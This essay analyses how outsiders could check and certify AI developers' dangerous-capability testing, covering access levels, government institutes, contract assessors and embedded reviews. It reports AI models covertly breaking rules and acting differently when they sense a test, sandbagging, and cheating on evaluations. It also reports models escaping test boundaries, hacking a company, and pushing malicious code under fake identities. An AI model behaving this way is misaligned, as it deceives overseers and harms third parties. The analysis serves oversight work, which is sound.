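When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had used black-box access and a few summary documents. Their main objection to black-box access was that auditors can test only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. The results also depend on the imagination of whoever wrote the queries, and a developer that knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem.

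With white-box access, an assessor can search more systematically for inputs that make the model fail by using gradients, which measure how small changes inside the system would change its output. People developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 this way on open models, then tried them on GPT-4. This argument for white-box access is strongest for tests of safeguards, where a single input that gets through may be enough. For capability tests, the argument for fine-tuning is more relevant, because fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

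Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds that models now recognise tests, an argument for deeper access that was less pressing in 2024. In one experiment, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which o3 suspected a test raised its rate of covert actions (such as secretly breaking a rule) from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outsider with ordinary black-box access can't make these edits and can't rely on the model to mention its suspicions. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken awareness of a test in 6.5% of cases, while the model expressed such awareness in only 0.8%.

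Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to see a model's raw reasoning and internal activity, fine-tune it, and test versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer has a way to reduce a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to use it too. More generally, it asks that they get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary.

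Apollo is itself an evaluator, so it has an interest in getting this access. Its argument is also limited to loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control. The o3 experiment measured how a model tends to behave, which matters for a capability test only if the model sandbags. In the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, where models did sandbag, internal activity was a less reliable guide than fine-tuning. For certifying capability tests, the evidence so far supports asking for fine-tuning first and using readings of internal activity as a second check.

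The rule about equivalent access seems right for a certifier, whatever one thinks of probes. If Tarn's report cites internal readings as evidence that Tarn 4 wasn't sandbagging, nobody can certify that claim without being able to repeat them.

### What the records can settle

A certifier can do much of her work without access to the model. She can check the attempts, the scoring and the choice of tasks using the run records, transcripts, scoring code, task files and risk model, and she could search the training data for leaked tasks. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of material "outside-the-box" access and treat it as separate from access to the weights.

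An assessor can check for cheating by reading transcripts, without access to the model's weights. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, to make sure cheating hasn't inflated the scores. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking the model about its behavior can't replace reading the transcripts, because in AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

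The certifier needs to run the model to find out whether Tarn's elicitation was good enough. A pre-release interface to the helpful-only version is usually enough for this. To check for hidden abilities, she also needs to be able to fine-tune the model and perhaps see its internal activity. I can't name a routine certification task that would require her to have her own copy of the weights.

The RUSI report suggests that the records are also among the safer things to share. Hurel and colleagues rate several types of access against a list of security risks. They find the lowest overall risk in ordinary queries and in evaluation data and results, and the highest in the ability to change a model's internals. Nobody can steal the model by reading its test logs, but evaluation data still scores high for accidental exposure because a leak could reveal sensitive findings and methods, for example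 through a transcript of a successful attack.

### Theft, leaks and staff time

Developers have good reason to be careful about giving assessors deeper access. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model's weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Researchers have shown that even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. A malicious assessor could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and an assessor who works for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

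Hurel and colleagues mapped such risks in a project supported by Google, drawing on three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. They acknowledge that their ratings are indicative and that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real cases, such as that of a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets, didn't involve assessors. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk than assessors for some kinds of leak, because developers regularly recruit researchers from one another.

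The main technical answer is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let assessors send programs to run on them. In one version, assessors build their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit the finished tests to run on the real model. It is difficult to decide what information may leave the servers, because some combinations of weights and internal activity would let assessors reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore propose a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

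An assessor who needs freer access can work on site in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities on this principle. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", people who may see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip, could let a developer and an assessor run a test together without either seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, though only on small systems not in production use.

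Keeping the assessor's tests secret also matters, because Tarn could train its next model on any test questions it sees arrive at its servers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

The RUSI report also recommends ordinary security practices: screening assessors, logging their sessions, giving them hardware security keys and making their credentials expire automatically. Contracts can require assessors to destroy data and report breaches. These measures address stolen credentials and accounts left open after the work ends, which Hurel and colleagues found to be risks across almost every type of access.

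The objection about staff time is harder to answer. Someone at the developer has to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms, to reduce negotiation, and a dedicated liaison. Standard terms should help, but a liaison would also take up staff time.

### What the assessor takes on trust

Even an assessor with generous access must trust the developer on something, if only that she has seen all the records. Brundage and colleagues built their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) around this reliance. Each level describes how much confidence an audit can give, and the assessor takes less on trust at each higher level. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

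| Level | What the assessor sees | What she takes on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an interface, including its reasoning, and a little internal information | Most of what the company tells her | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving her | Early to mid-2026 |
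| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

These levels cover a company's safety and security as a whole, so they require more than certifying its testing would. AAL-2 still suits that narrower job well. The auditor reruns a sample of the developer's internal tests to confirm that the company carried them out as described, and she can detect sloppiness and cherry-picked results in the areas she examines. An AAL-1 assessor runs her own tests for a few weeks and can report that she found nothing alarming, which is closer to a second opinion. Brundage and colleagues estimate,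 with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more.

Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and their dates for both assume large investments starting soon. AAL-3 depends on compute accounting, a record of how the company used its computing power that is complete enough to expose an undisclosed training run, which is hard to do well. The company would also have to let several accredited auditors spend years examining anything they liked. AAL-4 has to work against a company that is trying hard to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms-control treaty. It requires logging software with mathematically proven properties, and auditors would have to take sample chips apart to check for tampering.

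Suppose that Tarn did run three batches of 50 attempts and published only the one with no successes. An AAL-1 assessor would probably take Tarn's word for the number. An AAL-2 auditor might find the other batches in the testing logs, but not if Tarn had deleted them and given her a cleaned-up sample. Rerunning the test would give her a better chance. If the model's true success rate is 2%, another 50 attempts will produce at least one success 64% of the time. A success would show that the model can do the task, but not that Tarn had hidden anything, since an honest batch of 50 can also produce none. To prove concealment, she would need to find the computing power that the missing attempts used. At 100 million tokens each, those 100 attempts come to at most 10 billion tokens, which could easily go unnoticed in a large company's ordinary traffic. Only AAL-4 aims to catch hidden jobs that small.

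## Government testing institutes

Two government bodies already get some of the access that a certifier would need. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models before release, often with the safeguards off. CAISI is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

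### How an official test runs

Suppose Tarn offers Tarn 4 to UK AISI before release. The two first need an agreement, because AISI has no power to demand a model. AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a May 2026 partnership with Microsoft.

Before a model arrives, AISI staff write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, which gives research directors and outside advisers time to criticise them. The plan also covers the kind of headline statements to expect, though staff settle the final prompts only once they have the model. AISI compares this to preregistration in science. Planning in advance makes it harder for a tester to pick the most striking analysis after seeing the results, and a certifier could reasonably ask Tarn to plan its tests the same way.

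Tarn then gives AISI access to the model. AISI asks for the version that customers will get, a helpful-only version, a way to turn safeguards on and off, and an interface for fine-tuning. This is roughly the AL2 access that Charnock and colleagues describe. AISI also asks for regular discussions with the company's own testers, including about their results. It protects Tarn's secrets by giving each company and each exercise a code name and restricting the material to staff on a named list. It also asks developers to guarantee that they won't log its queries, so that its own secrets are protected. These requests date from 2024, and a developer can refuse any of them.

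A surprising result in the lightest tier of tests triggers slower work by experts. The experts usually try each scenario only once, so they learn a lot about how a model fails or succeeds but little about how often. They also have little time if release is close. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a proxy, an earlier version that resembles the final model, but nobody has settled how similar the two must be. Anyone using proxy tests to certify Tarn 4 would need to know how similar is similar enough.

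AISI reports its findings to Tarn, ideally before a model is released, and Tarn decides what to fix. The public may hear little about those findings. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute publishes some of its research but keeps much of it private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies.

CAISI works in a similar way, with more emphasis on national security. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. Developers often supply CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and the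 agreements allow testing in classified settings.

CAISI also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is a lot of experience for a small office, but NIST did not list the evaluations, so outsiders can't tell which developers' tests they might relate to or whether the results agreed.

### A second test

AISI has never claimed to certify anything, because its staff test models themselves and don't grade developers' testing. They write their own tasks, build their own scaffolds and report what the model did. They ask for the developer's results to calibrate this work. In Carnahan and Phelps's terms, AISI does testing without an attestation.

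Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because of its hacking ability, and AISI published its own findings on the model six days after the announcement. According to a summary of the evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the model a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These results are good evidence that Anthropic was right about the model, but they don't show whether Anthropic's own tests had enough attempts or a sensible budget.

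A disagreement would reveal more, but few have been published. The nearest case was in December 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before release. According to Raconteur's summary, o1 did worse than the older GPT-4o at general reasoning and coding, and had reliability and tooling problems. OpenAI had presented o1 as a model for hard reasoning problems, but it was not the institutes' job to find out whose tests were at fault.

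Disagreements about safeguards are easier to settle, because a developer can try a reported jailbreak and see whether it works. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Those cards list none found by CAISI. If AISI gets a dangerous answer from a model whose safeguards the company thought adequate, it has found a weakness in the company's testing as well as in the model. A different score on a hacking test doesn't clearly show that the company's testing was weak.

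The way the institutes publish also hides disagreements. When Raconteur profiled AISI, it had tested 22 models without naming them and had published only two detailed evaluations, so readers couldn't compare most of its results with developers' system cards. AISI has since published more tests of named models, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) sets out some of its methods for testing how models choose to behave. But its results can still come after a model's release. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

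One line of AISI's work comes close to checking a company's own methods. In July 2026 it described how its researchers test AI companies' safety systems by attacking the monitors that the companies use to watch their own models. AISI could check capability tests in the same way, by rerunning a sample of Tarn's tests as an AAL-2 auditor would. It has staff who would know how to do this, but it would need a written standard and Tarn's permission.

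### Independence from the companies

Governments fund both institutes, so neither relies on fees from the developers it tests. AISI has also dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest in its leadership. Ian Hogarth, its chair and co-founder, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was heading for $900 billion. Hogarth told The New York Times that the decision had been "expensive".

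Conflicts of interest among staff are harder to remove. Much of the expertise comes from the companies, and some AISI staff describe their time there as a government "tour of duty". When they leave, an obvious next employer is a company whose models they have just tested. Nobody has shown that this has softened a finding, but a formal certifier would need rules about it. AISI also calls itself a "constructive partner" to developers and helps them strengthen their safeguards. This work is useful, but a certifier shouldn't have to judge tests that its own staff helped to design.

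The bigger weakness is that the companies decide what the institutes see. AISI was the only government body outside the US to get Mythos for testing in April 2026, and Anthropic could have chosen to give it to none. An institute may also worry that publishing a damaging report will affect its access to the next model, even if the developer makes no threat. According to The New York Times, AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models. They therefore couldn't vouch that a developer had kept its test questions out of the training data.

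CAISI's mandate is a further problem, because the office that is supposed to find out whether American models are dangerous must also promote American technology. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office as industry's main point of contact in the US government. The office's duties include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring that the US dominates international standards. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to another department because Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth.

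### Independence from politics

CAISI had three leaders between April and July 2026. The first, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days. According to Transformer, the White House had him removed, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic, and PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a similar report in The Hill. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's statement that Burns was still going through the joining process and that the department had decided to go in another direction. The accounts differ on whether he had started and why he left, but in both, officials dropped him.

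His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Representative Ro Khanna instead counts Fall's departure as a second ousting in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). The head of NIST took over as acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still hadn't in November.

The most important change for certification came in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because other researchers build on its findings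 (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

The pause was partial. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and in July it published the joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. But neither assessment checks OpenAI's or Anthropic's own tests. CAISI has also kept issuing guidance. According to NIST, a draft on how to measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

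The executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, moved part of the testing elsewhere. According to Budd's letter, the order directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The three officials also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

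The case for secrecy is reasonable. A detailed report that a model can break into a certain kind of system could help attackers, and the NSA knows more than NIST about how real attackers work. Budd himself praises the NSA's expertise. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), however, argues that cuts to agencies and susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's oversight. Even excellent classified tests can't reassure people who aren't allowed to read them. A short public statement of the kind STREAM proposes would avoid much of this problem.

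In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. In November, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who wished to remain anonymous. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the tech industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions.

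The defenders have a point, because CAISI has had little influence where it is. Transformer reports that CAISI was only marginally involved when the administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable, even though it had apparently tested the model days earlier. But gaining influence would not make CAISI more independent. A certifier has to be able to say that a favoured company did its testing badly, and a director who works for the White House may find that difficult.

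Nothing comparable has come out about AISI, but it too is part of a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its freedom seems to depend more on ministers choosing not to interfere than on anything that would stop them.

### When the official test goes wrong

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI test in July 2026. Staff were using seven models to compare two simulated networks. They had given the models open internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards, which was standard for such tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence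 of real-world harm.

AISI blamed its own arrangements as well as the models. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the model to treat the intended route to solving the task as unworkable. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and didn't reconsider it soon enough. It also had no dedicated system for monitoring the tests as they ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and a general security alert detected it on 28 July.

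The incident also made the test a less reliable measurement. One model left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had created, and later runs found and used them. This meant the runs weren't independent, so if Tarn had reported a success rate from runs like these, a certifier should have rejected it.

AISI handled the aftermath well. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published its own failings a week later. Few developers have been as frank about a failed test. AISI has since tightened internet access, and it promised live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable and an audit of its earlier tests. It also planned an independent review by METR, though in August the two were still working out the scope.

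Anthropic, the model's developer, also investigated. Its report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), counts unauthorised actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs, which matches AISI's figures. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

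The two investigations left a disagreement unresolved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Readers can assess the dispute because both sides published their analyses, and publishing both would also be useful for capability tests.

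Private testers make similar mistakes. Anthropic found four other incidents in cyber tests that a single outside partner had built. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. AISI made errors of this kind despite being a government body, so an official certifier would need outside inspection too. METR's planned review is a start, but AISI arranged it after something had gone wrong, and a certifier would need them routinely.

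### What Congress might change

American law could give the testers powers they now lack. The most modest proposal is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026. It would write CAISI's existing role into law, making the office harder to abolish, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer's account suggests that CAISI would mostly keep doing what it does now, with more stability. Developers could still refuse to take part.

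Three stronger proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | What it could mean for a developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Officials could look at the tests but might have no legal yardstick for judging them |
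| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Officials would have to decide whether the evidence was good enough |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Officials could watch the testing and ask for the records |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, and much would depend on the regulations. The SAFE AI Act looks the most useful for the quality of testing, because an evaluator working inside Tarn has a fair chance of noticing any batches of attempts that Tarn left unpublished. Approval before release would give officials more power over the outcome, but if they saw only Tarn's report, they could easily approve a model based on a bad test. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

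Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Poor testing would almost never meet that standard, because a poor test leaves it unclear how dangerous the model is. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part, which would have overridden some state laws.

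Legal powers would make the testers less dependent on the companies' goodwill but wouldn't protect them from politicians. All three of the stronger bills would put the regulator in the department where CAISI lost two directors in four months. If officials can replace the regulator's head as easily as they replaced Burns, a company with allies in the White House may not need to worry much about the regulator's tests. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish at least a summary of each finding would reduce this risk more than another power over developers would.

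## Private assessors working by contract with developers

Private assessors don't answer to ministers, but they normally see an unreleased model only when its developer invites them in. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete on their own. Apollo Research tests for deception, SecureBio for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon, and Irregular for hacking. Much larger firms are now joining them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

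*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and asks people not to say that METR audited either model. Assessors have since gained much more access, but doubts remain about the field's science and independence, as Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

### Fresh tests, expert help and reviews

Private assessors provide developers with three services, only one of which involves examining the developer's own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes all three.

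The most familiar kind of outside assessment is a fresh test, in which outsiders apply their own methods to an early version of the model. For GPT-5, these tests covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning laboratory work and hacking. METR's work on GPT-5.4 shows how much skill they take. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the model's success rate first suggested it could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR staff found that some of the successes came from cheating. This second opinion on the model is valuable, but METR could have produced it without looking at any of OpenAI's own tests.

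Developers also bring in subject experts. OpenAI gave a panel of them helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and asked them to try biological scenarios of their own. The experts scored how useful the models' guidance would be to someone like themselves and to a novice. OpenAI used the scores in its assessment of the models. People who do this work are in effect part of the developer's testing team, so they shouldn't also certify the tests.

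The service closest to certification is a review of the developer's own test and reasoning. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the AI developers' industry group Frontier Model Forum, calls this "confirmation" and describes three ways to do it. An assessor can rerun the developer's test with the same prompts and scoring, preferably where a result was surprising or close to a threshold. She can review the method, for instance asking whether Tarn's capture-the-flag challenges measure the ability to attack a network or only to solve puzzles. She can also check whether the results support the developer's conclusion about safety, including whether the developer treats a failure to find an ability as proof that the model lacks it.

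To certify Tarn's test, an assessor would have to rerun it, review its method and check the argument, because each approach has a gap. A rerun needs nearly the same model and complete documentation, which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges is often difficult to arrange. A review of the method can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs, such as a crash in Tarn's simulated network. An assessor who checks only the argument relies on documents that may describe the test the developer planned rather than the one it ran.

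The best-documented case of a review that changed a developer's test concerns gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. Because anyone can retrain a model once its weights are public, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss itself to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and in particular whether it could reach the High threshold in biology or hacking. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to review it instead. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared its methods and the records of its test runs with the assessors and collected their structured recommendations.

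The assessors' feedback changed the final retraining process. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. This resembles peer review at a journal, except that the author chose the reviewers and had the final say. It is still a better basis for certification than another test, because readers learn what outsiders thought was wrong with the original method. METR does related work at Anthropic and has reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports over the past year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

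### One engagement from invitation to publication

Suppose that Tarn hires Quill, a fictional security firm, to test Tarn 4's hacking ability before release.

Tarn decides whether to have an outside test, which firm to ask and how long before the release to ask. A company that commissions tests case by case may do so mainly when it expects good results. Quill can refuse, and some assessors say when they would. SecureBio, for example, reserves the right to decline a job if there isn't enough protection against harmful use of its tests.

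OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, which most companies have not done. Under these agreements, the assessor is a "Supplier" and must keep certain information confidential, including its own work product and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the results.

Tarn also decides what access Quill gets. By default, OpenAI gives testers a model that is ready for the public, with deeper access where the test needs it. For GPT-5, it gave testers in biology and hacking versions with and without safeguards, let several organisations read the model's reasoning, and shared selected results from its own tests. An assessor can't judge a developer's testing from results that the developer picked out. SecureBio asks for models without safety filters or safety training, and says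 in its public report if its access was too limited to assess something properly.

Quill has the most control during testing, when it chooses the tasks and interprets the results, though Tarn can still influence both. OpenAI gives outside testers guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. This is sensible, because GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the software around it preserved the important parts of its earlier work. A tester who didn't know this would have underestimated the model. But if Quill used only Tarn's recommended setup, it would repeat any weakness in Tarn's elicitation, and the matching scores would look like confirmation. Quill should run the recommended setup and at least one of its own.

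To stop developers from training on its questions, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private, withholds the answers to others and reports only summary scores. It also compares scores on the private tasks with scores on the rest. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of a technical solution, in which AVERI, an auditing research institute, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, though AVERI still had to trust part of the chain that Google controlled.

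OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two of its partners. The same thing had happened in AISI's July test.

Quill then sends Tarn a draft. Practice varies a lot at this stage. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information but does not let them remove unfavourable findings. OpenAI's published contract terms are stricter and require the assessor to get written approval before publishing research. OpenAI says it reviews such work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking for factual errors is reasonable, since an assessor can easily misunderstand an unfamiliar system, but a right to approve the text is much broader than a right to correct errors in it.

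One of these terms is especially awkward for capability testing. OpenAI's excerpts treat the outputs of any unreleased version of a model as confidential, even if a different version is on sale. Companies don't normally release the helpful-only version, so an assessor would need permission to publish the results that best show what the model can do. One excerpt lifts the restriction after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the results for Tarn 4 will interest few people.

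Tarn controls its own model report, which may contain only a summary of Quill's work. Quill might also publish a full report, as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all done after OpenAI's review. When disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context, and it corrects errors publicly. A certifier would need at least this much freedom, because if Tarn alone published the certificate, it could leave out the sentence saying what the certificate didn't cover.

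### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get much the same access as employees to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two pilots.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic examining part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The assessment found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. METR's public report doesn't describe any formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a weakness.

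The other pilot followed a serious incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A small team from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, went to OpenAI to investigate. They had planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits when drafts of the report raised questions. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, too many to read by hand, so they analyzed them with AI agents, which were often unreliable. The analysis cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

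In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, committing the company to hosting a review team with ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Among other chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI also pledged employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Amodei also proposed that Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

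Anthropic said on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. OpenAI can reasonably call it a first phase, but it will have to widen the access later to keep Altman's promise.

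### What an insider could learn about the tests

Charnock and colleagues designed their proposal mainly for the risks of AI that developers use internally. They leave out tests of a finished model before release because assessors can usually run those remotely. Leaving them out is right if the goal is a second opinion on the model, but an assessor who wants to judge the developer's own testing has much more to gain from being inside the company.

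She could search the logs for Tarn's two unpublished batches of attempts and ask the engineers who ran them. The investigators at OpenAI similarly asked how the company had assembled its data and requested a fuller set of transcripts. But internal records can be incomplete. The investigators estimated that the transcripts were missing around 10% of the agents' activity because of resets and runs that ended early.

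She could also find out why the elicitation stopped. Tarn might report only that its engineers tried several prompts. In an interview, one of them might admit that they stopped when the release date arrived, though the score was still rising. Staff often know such things without writing them down. Charnock and colleagues also want embedded assessors to attend important meetings. At Tarn, an assessor could attend the meeting where managers decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and would then know whether the testers had objected.

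Records from earlier in training could reveal still more. Charnock and colleagues suggest looking for worrying behaviour that increases during training and then suddenly disappears, and the same check would work for abilities. If Tarn 4's hacking score rose for months and then collapsed in the final version, Tarn might have removed the ability, or the model might have learned to hide it or to refuse. Someone who tested only the final version would see an unremarkable low score.

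Employees can adapt to an assessor's presence, for example by censoring themselves or moving sensitive conversations to channels she can't read. If she stays for years, she may also become too friendly with the people she judges. Charnock et al. suggest that her colleagues outside the company review her findings, and that staff rotate where there are enough qualified people. They still favour a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because a developer's systems change too quickly for occasional visits. For capability testing, a continuous presence would also make it harder for Tarn to prepare one exemplary test for the assessor's visit and run the rest carelessly.

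All this is still a prediction. Neither pilot set out to judge whether a company's capability tests were any good.

### The evaluators' conditions and the actual terms

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions for credible work. The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which METR and SecureBio have begun to use. The table compares the five conditions with what developers have agreed to so far.

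| The Forum's condition | Known terms and practice |
|---|---|
| Assessors are independent of the developer, keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings | OpenAI rules out payment that depends on results, but its published 2025 terms require written approval before publication |
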